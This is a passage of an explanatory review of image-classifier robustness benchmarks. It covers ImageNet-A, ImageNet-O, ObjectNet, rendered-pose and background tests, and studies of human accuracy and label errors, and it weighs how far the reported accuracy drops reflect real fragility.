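During the cropping, the volunteers removed 127 images, or 1.7% of the set. Some showed objects from two classes, such as a pug and a Rottweiler, and others did not show the labelled object, such as an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance. Errors this rare cannot explain a 90-point drop. Objects from outside the 200 classes were more common, because the students had checked only for those classes. Such an object can mislead a network if it resembles one of the 200.

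Taesiri and colleagues took one enlarged crop from the middle of every ImageNet-A photograph, without using any information about where the object was. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%, about the level of some methods designed specifically for robustness. The objects in ImageNet-A are thus often near the centre but small. Some of the progress on ImageNet-A may come from networks learning to zoom in on the middle of a picture rather than to recognise objects in unusual forms.

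They also tried 324 crops and zoom levels for each photograph and counted it as solved if a network got any of them right. ResNet-50 solved 66.7% of ImageNet-A this way and CLIP 98.5%. The ResNet-50 figure means little, since guessing a new class each time would cover all 200 classes within 324 tries. With only the 36 most useful crops, ResNet-50 solved 55.7%, compared with 18% for guessing. This is better evidence that the network can recognise many of the objects, but choosing crops because they worked well favours the networks.

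Finding the right crop is much harder without knowing the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues used a method that adjusts a network to each test image until its predictions are consistent across 16 random crops. On ImageNet-A, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 only from 0.00% to 1.31%, and that of a ResNet-50 with stronger training from 7.97% to 13.61%.

Whether a distracting background makes the test unfair depends on what the classifier is for. Li and colleagues thought an ideal classifier should cope with unusual backgrounds and small objects, but noted that many practical systems first use a detector to find the object. For those systems they built ImageNet-A-Plus, 3,286 images cropped so that the objects were about as large as in ImageNet, again removing every image that ResNet-50 got right. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6% on these images, compared with 35.5% on the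 uncropped versions, and still made mistakes with texture and unusual shapes. The background is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but networks also failed on objects that filled the frame.

### ImageNet-O and unknown objects

A classifier cannot answer "none of these", so it divides 100% of its confidence among the classes it knows, even for a photograph of something else. If the highest share were lower for unknown objects, a low value could serve as a warning. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), Basart, who also worked on ImageNet-A, gives two examples of responses to such a warning. A robot could hand control to an operator, and a medical system could pass a case to a doctor.

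Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to test whether classifiers can detect images from classes they weren't trained on. They removed the 1,000 competition classes from the full ImageNet database, kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Some show close relatives of the competition classes, such as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, when "triceratops" is one of the 1,000. Earlier tests used images that differed from ImageNet in many ways, such as close-ups of textures, and a network could detect some of those without recognizing what they showed.

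To score a network, the researchers mixed the 2,000 unknown images with 10,000 ordinary validation images from 200 known classes and ranked all 12,000 by the network's confidence, lowest first. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown images found so far. The network's score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and 2,000/12,000, or 16.7%, for a random one.

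ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DenseNet-121 16.1%, so their confidence was no better than chance at separating known from unknown objects. Res2Net-152 reached 23.9% and DeiT-base 24.8%. Three other methods of detecting unknown images, including training the network to estimate its own confidence, did not substantially improve the scores. As with ImageNet-A, the network used to select the images was bound to score poorly, so the failure of the other networks is more informative. The scores do not show how often networks are overconfident about unknown objects in general.

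Some of the "unknown" images in ImageNet-O show known objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from the dataset and found objects from the 1,000 known classes in 20.2% of those they could judge. Some classes overlap in meaning, such as "pickle" and "cucumber", and other photographs have a known object in the background.

Faulty test images can penalise the better network. One photograph in the test sets shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of some oranges. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the scoring counted this as an error. ResNet-50 missed them and guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. The faulty images do not explain the near-chance scores, however, because a network that ranked all the truly unknown images first would still score at least about 80%.

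Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that they checked one by one. A newer set suggests that filtering is not the only cause of the problem. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) used 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show no ImageNet class, although the original workers had accepted them. When they set each detection method to accept 95% of ordinary images as known, every combination of network and method they tried also accepted at least 51% of the unknown ones.

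## What happened when viewpoint, rotation and background were randomised?

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A both consist of photographs that people had already put on the web. People usually photograph a teapot from the side, upright on a table, so a network trained on such pictures may learn to recognise the table along with the teapot. *ObjectNet* (2019) describes a test set of 50,000 photographs that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues commissioned to avoid these typical poses and settings.

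Barbu and colleagues argued that image datasets lack the controls of a scientific experiment. A researcher testing whether people can tell two wines apart by taste hides the labels so that nobody can succeed by reading them. Makers of image datasets have mostly relied on size instead, hoping that accidental links between objects and their surroundings will average out. But size does not remove a link that runs through the whole source, such as Flickr users' preference for upright objects in their usual places. Barbu and colleagues thought that networks do poorly on new datasets because they have learned such links, and that they improve quickly after training on a few of the new images because they pick up the new dataset's links.

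### Collecting the photographs

Workers on Mechanical Turk took the photographs in their own homes. For each photograph, a program randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object.

The worker's phone listed ten kinds of object, and the worker picked one that was in the house or asked for ten more. The program offered uncommon objects more often to keep the classes about the same size. It described each object in a few words, without example photographs, which would have steered workers towards objects that looked like the example. The phone then displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation of the box turning from its usual position into the required one. The worker took the object to the chosen room, posed it, lined it up with the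 same box drawn over the camera view and took the picture. Workers could match the required rotation to within about 20 degrees.

The researchers started with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were unsuitable, for example because workers could not move them safely, and 52 that were too rare. Of the 313 remaining classes, 113 are also in ImageNet.

In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The researchers checked each one and removed about 48%. About 23% of all images were photographs of a picture on a screen, taken by workers who did not own the object. About 20% came from centres where many workers would have used the same rooms, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some images had more than one of these problems. The researchers rejected only clear violations, so that the test set would not favour pictures that are easy for people.

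The researchers did not try to make the photographs difficult in other ways. Most objects are near the centre of the picture and little or nothing hides them.

ObjectNet also has no training set, because training and test images collected together can share correlations that people do not notice but a large network exploits. Its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model's parameters. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove just before testing. Anyone who finds a picture with this border in a training set, for instance through a reverse image search, knows that test images have leaked. Such leaks had happened before, for example when a popular dataset of bird photographs shared images with ImageNet.

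### The drop and the effect of each control

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet and PNASNet. They compared each network's accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet images from the 113 classes the datasets share. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, more than three times the drop on ImageNetV2. ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two datasets did not close from 2012 to 2018.

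ObjectNet did not use a classifier to choose its photographs, so its scores are easier to interpret than scores on ImageNet-A. They estimate accuracy on a definable population, household objects in random poses in people's homes. The scores are not estimates of accuracy on ordinary household photographs, which rarely show objects in unusual poses, such as a teapot lying on its side.

Random assignment can also show what caused a failure, which is difficult with images found on the web. If a network fails on a web photograph of an overturned chair in a bathroom, the cause could be the chair's position, the room, or something else common in such pictures, such as poor light or a broken chair. In ObjectNet, the program chose the room regardless of the chair or its rotation. If a network recognises chairs more often in bedrooms than in kitchens, the difference must come from the rooms, from chance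 or from the photographs the researchers removed.

For ResNet-152, Barbu and colleagues reported these differences in accuracy between the best and worst settings of each control:

| Control | Number of settings | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Background (room) | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 50 | 20 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 15 |

The researchers calculated these gaps in a way that makes the effects look larger than they are. For each class, they ranked the settings from best to worst by the network's accuracy, then averaged the results across classes. They expected roughly equal accuracies if the settings did not matter, but ranking produces a gap even then. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. If a network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, its measured accuracy in each room would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of the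 four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points on average by chance. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints. Chance matters less for classes the network nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but it could still account for much of the reported gaps for rooms and viewpoints. With 50 rotations, each class has only about three photographs per rotation, too few for a reliable ranking. Ranking the settings on half the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would have avoided the problem.

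Barbu and colleagues also reported that accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels when they kept only the settings on which networks did better. This result has the same weakness, because there are 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation but only about 164 photographs per class. Choosing the best combinations is therefore close to choosing the photographs that the network classified correctly. The experiment was well designed to measure the effect of each control, but the published analysis leaves the size of each effect uncertain.

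It is also uncertain how much of the 40 to 45 point drop the three controls explain together. ObjectNet and ImageNet differ in many other ways that nobody randomised, including the cameras, the homes, the particular objects and how much of the picture the object fills.

### Training on ObjectNet's images

To show that the difficulty lay in the controls, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their own rule and trained on some ObjectNet images. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the features that the network has computed into scores for each class. These are its top-1 accuracies, in per cent:

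| Training images per class | Classes shared with ImageNet | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | |
| 8 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 64 | 50 | 31 |

Training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 10 points on ObjectNet, compared with about 37 points in a survey of 11 other datasets by Simon Kornblith and colleagues. Barbu and colleagues concluded that a network cannot learn easy patterns from a sample of ObjectNet's images, because randomising viewpoint, rotation and background has removed them.

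This is reasonable evidence that ObjectNet has few shortcuts to learn, but it does not show that networks cannot learn to handle unusual poses. Retraining the last layer leaves the network's features unchanged, so it can do little if those features differ greatly between an upright chair and an overturned one. Even so, accuracy rose by 21 points, about half the original drop.

### Whole scenes and single objects

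Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that Barbu and colleagues had given the networks the wrong task. Many ObjectNet pictures show a room containing several objects, unlike ImageNet's close-ups, and so require an object detector. Barbu and colleagues had used that term for networks that only classify. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran classifiers on the contents of the boxes.

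Using the boxes raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the published results. The code for ObjectNet was not available, so Borji also ran his own code on the whole images, and the boxes raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points over those scores. His whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over altered copies of each image, as the ObjectNet team may have done. The smaller figure probably understates the gain, because the published results may come from a stronger procedure, while the larger one starts from an unusually low score. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

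Even so, boxes do not close the gap. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, estimated that a gain of 30 points over the best published results would still leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. He therefore agreed with Barbu and colleagues that networks do much worse on ObjectNet, but thought their figure overstated the drop in object recognition.

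Like the crops of ImageNet-A photographs, Borji's boxes remove the background but also enlarge the object. They also centre it and cut out other objects the network might have named. So D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) go too far in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* when they say that his result traces a large portion of the drop to a bias in the objects' backgrounds.

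Another of Borji's experiments separates some of these effects. He took 1,000 photographs from ten classes of COCO, a dataset that includes an outline of each object, and further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on 700 of them. On the other 300, it scored 66.9% with whole photographs, 78% with photographs cropped to a box around the object, and 80.3% when he blacked out everything outside the object's outline. The network had trained on the same kind of picture each time, so a mismatch between training and test images cannot explain the whole difference. Most of the gain came from cropping to the box, which covered about a third of the photograph on average. Blacking out the background added only 2.3 points, which could be chance on 300 images.

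Experiments by D'Amario and colleagues suggest that a background can make learning harder even when it is unrelated to the label. They trained networks to tell dog breeds apart, assuming that breed has little to do with where a dog is photographed. The networks needed fewer examples when the researchers blacked out the background, and fewer still when they cropped it away and enlarged the dog. Once the background was black, centring the dog or fixing its size made hardly any further difference. Barbu and colleagues had blamed misleading links between objects and backgrounds. These results suggest an additional problem, which is that a network needs examples to learn which part of the picture to ignore.

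Object detectors also do much worse on ObjectNet, which suggests that classifiers' trouble there is not only in finding the object. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Borji tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet images from classes that the datasets share. The better detector's average precision, which also depends on accurate boxes, was 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet. These figures probably overstate the drop somewhat, because Borji marked only one object in each ObjectNet image, so a detector could lose points for correctly finding a second one.

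Borji also pointed out that ObjectNet has biases. It contains only indoor objects that many people own and can move, and none that are very large, very small, fragile or dangerous. Barbu and colleagues acknowledged most of this, and added that some poses are harder to achieve for some objects, so pose and class are still linked. Borji noticed that a hand hides part of the object in many pictures. Objects in unusual positions often have to be held or propped up, and the instructions let workers choose which, so some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from rotation may come from hands covering the object. He also found some wrong labels and some pictures that are hard for people, although Barbu and colleagues had estimated human accuracy at around 95% in a small trial.

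### Rotating objects in a computer

With computer graphics, a researcher can rotate an object without changing anything else in the picture. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered them on a plain background. Inception-v3, which has 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet, correctly classified 83.23% of the renderings from common viewpoints, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle.

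The researchers then gave each object random rotations and positions. For the median object, the network was right only 3.09% of the time. Changing the lighting made little difference. They also started from random poses that the network got right and varied one quantity at a time to find the smallest change that caused a mistake. A rotation of about 8 degrees or a sideways shift of two pixels was typically enough.

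The 3% reflects size and position as well as rotation, because the random positions ranged from very close to the camera to far away, which left many objects tiny or only partly visible. The small changes started from a random selection of the poses that the network got right. Since there were so few of these, many may already have been close to being misclassified, so the figure of 8 degrees does not mean that the network fails on an ordinary front view of a bus after such a small turn.

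Alcorn and colleagues reported that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet. This is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet was wrong about 99.7% of random poses anyway. YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of the same poses, which is more informative.

They also trained AlexNet on unusual poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2%. Learning how particular objects look from odd angles hardly helped the network recognise others of the same class. The experiment used only 30 training objects, so it cannot show whether training on thousands would have been enough for the network to recognise new ones.

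*Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on a much larger scale, using about 47,000 3D models from 1,156 categories, each rendered from 12 random angles. It tested CLIP and similar zero-shot classifiers, which had trained on hundreds of millions to billions of captioned images. Top-1 accuracy was between 21.4% and 32.9% over all the pictures, and between 43.9% and 52.3% when an object counted as recognised if the network got any of its 12 pictures right. The paper took the higher range to represent accuracy on a usual view and concluded that performance "dramatically degrades" from unusual angles.

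Rotation was not the only difficulty in their experiment. The networks failed to recognise about half the objects from any of the 12 angles, perhaps because there were so many categories to choose from or because the rendering was unrealistic. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the networks recognised the remaining objects from about half to two-thirds of the angles. That loss is substantial, but far smaller than the 97% failure rate in the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, which also varied size and position.

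ShapeNet allows a more direct comparison because it is a collection of 3D models in which all objects of a class face the same way, so accuracy can be measured for each viewpoint. In *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023), CLIP's accuracy was 23.8% on average over all viewpoints and classes, and about 40 percentage points higher from the best viewpoint for each class. Picking the best viewpoint by its measured accuracy exaggerates the gap, as it did in ObjectNet, because some viewpoints score well by chance. But a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be mostly chance if the classes contain more than a few objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) cites an earlier finding that networks do worst when an object is turned 90 degrees from its usual pose, whichever axis it turns around.

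### Changing the background alone

Other experiments keep the object as it is and change what is behind it. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, published in 2022, replaced the background of pictures of oddly posed objects with plain grey. Most networks got worse, so they had been using the background to guess the object, but the strongest networks improved. Rotating the background behind an upright object reduced the accuracy of some weaker networks but not of the strongest. Dependence on the background therefore seems to change as networks get better, and results for AlexNet or ResNet-152 may not hold for later designs.

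Later networks still lose accuracy when the setting is unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on objects against backgrounds that were progressively less related in meaning to the object. Accuracy fell steadily, with a gap of 14.46 points between the most and least related groups of backgrounds. Some of this drop might have occurred because objects were smaller or badly placed in implausible settings, or because some backgrounds would distract from any object. Adjusting for such differences reduced the decline to 9.93 points.

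### Gradual changes

ObjectNet and the rendered tests measure whether a network stays accurate under a change, but a user may also want to know how much change it can handle. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to vary the strength of 14 changes in weather and style, such as heavy snow or a cartoon look. None of the changes is to pose or viewpoint.

For each class and each change, they trained an adapter, a small set of numbers that shifts the generator's own parameters:

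new parameters = original parameters + *s* × adapter

At *s* = 0, the generator produces an ordinary picture of, say, a bus. As *s* grows, it adds more snow. The researchers switched the adapter off during the early steps of generation, which fix the overall layout, so that the object's shape stayed roughly the same. They also removed pictures that no longer showed the right class. A survey of people found that about 1% of the remaining pictures were faulty.

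A classifier's failure point on an image was the lowest strength of change, *s*, at which it gave the wrong class. Across more than 40 classifiers, failures increased gradually as snow increased, but many classifiers failed abruptly at about *s* = 1.5 as pictures turned into cartoons. The ranking of classifiers sometimes changed with *s*. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the classifiers it was compared with when the change was slight, but more when it was strong. A test set with a single level of difficulty would have shown only one of these rankings.

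Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather pictures with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by conditions such as snow and fog. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs stayed at around 95% accuracy on the generated pictures up to *s* = 1.5 and then declined, but its accuracy never fell as low as on the real weather photographs. The researchers attributed the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size, which are rarely separated from the weather when photographs are collected by hand. The generated weather may also have been milder than the real weather. Generated pictures can also link weather to other features, because the generator learned from captioned images on the web. If most of its snowy training pictures also showed mountains, asking for snow could add mountains too. Dünkel and colleagues accept that they cannot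 always attribute a failure to the change they asked for.

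## Were the images harder for people too, or wrongly labelled?

A drop in accuracy shows that a network is fragile only if the new photographs are about as easy for people as the old ones and their labels are right. If people also make more mistakes on the new photographs, those photographs are harder. If more of the new labels are wrong, or more of the new photographs show several objects, a network can score lower without making more real mistakes.

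### People on the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures

Recht and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10.1 pictures that every model got wrong and judged that people could recognise all of them. Because they had chosen the pictures themselves, they also tested nine graduate students at Berkeley. They ranked the pictures by how many models got them right and took roughly the hardest 5% of each test set, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 115 from CIFAR-10.1. The students saw them in random order and did not know which set each came from.

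The students averaged 77% on the old pictures and 78% on the new ones. Four did better on the old pictures and five on the new. These tiny pictures are hard for people, but the new set was no harder than the old one. With only 115 new pictures, though, the test could easily have missed a drop of several points in human accuracy, and the researchers called it preliminary.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 drop. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the original test labels with about 50 human votes per picture and found that the most common vote differed from the label for only 0.8% of pictures. To explain an eight-point drop, the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10.1 would have to be about ten times as high.

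### Five trained people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Testing people on ImageNet is harder, because few know its 1,000 classes and many of its photographs have more than one correct label. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) dealt with both problems in a year-long experiment, described in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*.

Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a network can be marked wrong for naming something else in the picture. One photograph labelled "picket fence" shows a groom and a gown in the foreground, with the fence behind them. Some classes also overlap. For example, every African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker". Other photographs are ambiguous, such as one of a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea.

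Three of the researchers collected the top predictions of 72 networks on 40,683 images from the original validation set and ImageNetV2. They judged each of the 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong, and found that 18% of the validation images had more than one correct label. Multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of an image's correct labels, was a median of 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy on the original images.

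Five of the researchers then learned the classes by practising on 3,000 old validation images, drilling themselves on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and writing a guide to 431 classes. For the test, each labelled 1,000 images from each set in mixed order. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per class, and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. Afterwards they judged which of the human answers were correct, mixing in networks' answers to limit bias.

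These are the multi-label accuracies in per cent. Shankar and colleagues calculated the drops before rounding.

| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | Drop | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
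| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

No person's accuracy changed by more than a point, while networks lost 5 to 8 points. With 1,000 images per set, each person's change is uncertain by about two points either way, so people's accuracy may have dropped slightly, but probably by less than the networks'. All five people had co-written the paper, and A, B and C had helped to judge the networks' answers on these images. Those three stayed away from the data for six months before their training. D and E had never seen the images, and their accuracy was just as stable.

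People and networks made different mistakes. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those showed objects. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. On object classes in ImageNetV2, the best person was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the best network. The five people were also 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet first appeared.

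People's labelling times suggest that ImageNetV2 may be slightly harder for people too, which fits the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured. The median labelling time was a minute or less for 77% of the old images and 73% of the new ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But harder images do not explain all of the networks' drop. On the images with median times of a minute or less, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 86.8% on the old set to 79.6% on the new one, and the best network's fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while no person's fell by more than a percentage point.

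### How long people need to look

When people score close to 100%, their accuracy cannot show which images they find harder, so Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured difficulty by viewing time. They took 2,500 ImageNet validation images and 2,500 ObjectNet images from 50 household classes and cropped each one around the object. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern to stop further processing. They then picked one of the 50 class names. Seven workers judged each image at each duration. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the workers recognised it.

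Viewing times were distributed similarly in the two datasets, and people were about as accurate on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. For networks, the datasets differed greatly even among images that people found equally hard. These are accuracies in per cent for ResNet-50 and the largest public version of CLIP:

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
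|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 94.4 | 80.3 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| 100 milliseconds | 85.2 | 62.9 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| 250 milliseconds | 79.6 | 44.8 | 89.2 | 80.5 |
| 10 seconds | 64.7 | 27.0 | 73.9 | 70.1 |

Both networks did worse on images that people needed longer to recognise, so the images that are hard for people and for networks partly overlap. But ResNet-50 was 14 points worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the images people recognised fastest, and 38 points worse for those they recognised slowest. Since each row compares images with the same viewing time, this gap cannot come from ObjectNet having more images that people find hard. CLIP had much smaller gaps in most rows.

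Mayo and colleagues could not say what makes an image slow to recognise. They thought the slow images seemed less typical and had more objects that were partly hidden or badly lit. But when they checked existing annotations of ImageNet photographs for 16 such features, including pose and lighting, they found no correlation with viewing time.

The procedure made ObjectNet easier for people. Cropping removed clutter, and the researchers chose only ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear, whereas they used every ImageNet validation image of the 50 classes. Choosing among 50 visible names is also easier than remembering 1,000.

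Viewing time matters especially when an object is in an unusual pose. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, followed by a burst of coloured noise. All of them later saw the same pictures again without a time limit, and took two seconds on average. Without the limit, people did very well and most networks did much worse. With the brief flashes, human accuracy fell to about the level of the networks. Having already seen the pictures may have helped people slightly, though the researchers expected this effect to be negligible because the task was so easy without a time limit.

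The finding suggests that people need extra processing to recognise an overturned chair, while most networks process a picture in a single pass. How easily people recognise objects in unusual poses therefore depends on how long they can look.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Shankar and colleagues checked the answers that networks gave. Other researchers have tried to correct the labels of the whole validation set, mostly to measure how much its faults lower networks' accuracy.

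For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had networks propose labels for each image and five people judge each proposal. They combined the judgements with a method that estimates how often each rater is mistaken. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, because it drew indirectly on expert websites. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left. A network's ReaL ("reassessed labels") accuracy is the share of the remaining images for which its top prediction is one of these labels. The method's weakness is that raters could not accept a label that no network had proposed.

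In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started afresh with ReImageNet. Annotators drew boxes around the noticeable objects in every image, and the researchers revised the class definitions because earlier corrections had kept the original ones. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel and colleagues, 2024) describes overlapping and ambiguous definitions, among other problems.

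Two other studies estimated the number of errors. Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, counted images whose label no annotator selected. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag doubtful labels, which crowd workers then checked. In a follow-up, experts reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged. These unflagged images made up 89% of the set, and about 16% of them had wrong labels, so the first count had missed errors in about 14% of all images.

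| Estimate | Images | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 test images | 0.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 images | 1.5% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | validation set | 6% |
| ReImageNet, as calculated by Guo | validation set | 11.1% |
| ReaL, as calculated by Guo | validation set | 15.7% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, with expert review | validation set | about 20% |

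The estimated share of wrong labels clearly depends on who checks them and how strictly. Russakovsky and colleagues accepted a label if its object was in the picture. ReImageNet uses almost the same rule, yet its estimate of wrong labels is nearly 40 times higher. ReaL and ReImageNet also differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images.

Wrong labels are especially common among the images that every network gets wrong, for the same reason that ImageNet-A needed review by hand. Guo found 1,892 validation images that all 66 ImageNet-trained networks in his study got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% were wrongly labelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no network had named anything present. Guo's paper is a single-author preprint, and he used AI agents to run the experiments and has not yet released the code. But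 his result agrees with an earlier expert review in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which, by Guo's summary, judged that about half of the best networks' remaining mistakes were not real mistakes.

### How much of the ImageNetV2 drop remains

Wrong and missing labels also lower scores on the original ImageNet images, so they can explain a drop only if they are more common in the new set or have a larger effect on scores there. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that a substantial part of the drop on ImageNetV2 arises because more of its images have several valid labels.

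When any correct label for an image counts, accuracy drops by 5 to 8 points instead of 11 to 14. In the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points by this measure, compared with 12.8 points in top-1 accuracy on the full sets. So roughly half to two-thirds of the drop remains. Because the experiment sampled 1,000 images per set, ResNet-50's 8.4-point drop has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

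Guo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from labels that are wrong rather than merely incomplete. ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the old images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label, which lowers its accuracy by 7 points. It gets about 37% of ImageNetV2 wrong, and 27% of those have a wrong label, which lowers its accuracy by 10 points. By this estimate, wrong labels account for about 3 points of ResNet-50's 12.8-point drop. However, the two sets of labels were checked separately. The ImageNetV2 figure relies on human relabelling from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024), and different standards could shift it by a few points.

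Counting any correct label removes about 4 to 6 points of the drop, and the adjustment for selection frequency by Engstrom and colleagues removes 8.1, leaving 3.6. The two corrections probably overlap, because workers may be less likely to tick a photograph in which the labelled object is one of several, so they can't simply be added together to explain more or less the whole drop. The adjustment also addresses a different question from the test by Shankar and colleagues, which showed that careful people can still classify the photographs that lower networks' accuracy.

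### How far "hard for models, easy for people" holds

The claim is well supported for ImageNetV2, although the networks' real accuracy drop there is about 5 to 8 points rather than 11 to 14. It is plausible for CIFAR-10.1, but the evidence comes from nine students and 115 new pictures.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Their estimate is for graduate students like those who selected the photographs, so other people would probably do worse. Guo asked one volunteer to check the labels of 200 random ImageNet-A images. The volunteer could not decide about 60 of them and judged 10% of the other 140 to be wrongly labelled. That is close to the 11.1% in ImageNet, which suggests that the students' review removed most of the bad labels that the filter had collected. The rate was much higher in ImageNet-Hard, a set built from CLIP's mistakes.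 Guo found that 32% of the photographs it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

A person with only written instructions could not decide about nearly a third of ImageNet-A's images. Even if all of those images were wrongly labelled, that would bring the share of wrong labels to 37%, which could not explain why networks scored about 2% in 2019. The claim therefore holds for ImageNet-A, but "easy for people" overstates it because of the undecided images.

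Correcting the labels can also change scores less than expected. On ImageNet-Hard's photographs from ImageNet, the best of Guo's 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when he added ReImageNet's labels to the accepted answers. When he instead accepted only the classes that ReImageNet found in each picture, and left out pictures with no ImageNet class, its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the correction also removed credit for answers that matched wrong labels.

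Barbu and colleagues' estimate that people are about 95% accurate on ObjectNet comes from a small trial. In a laboratory test of 200 images from both datasets, Mayo and colleagues found that 12 people were nearly 100% accurate when they had ten seconds to look, but the images were cropped. There is less evidence for whole photographs. Borji, who drew boxes on thousands of ObjectNet images, thought the dataset "pushes the limits of object recognition in both humans and machines".

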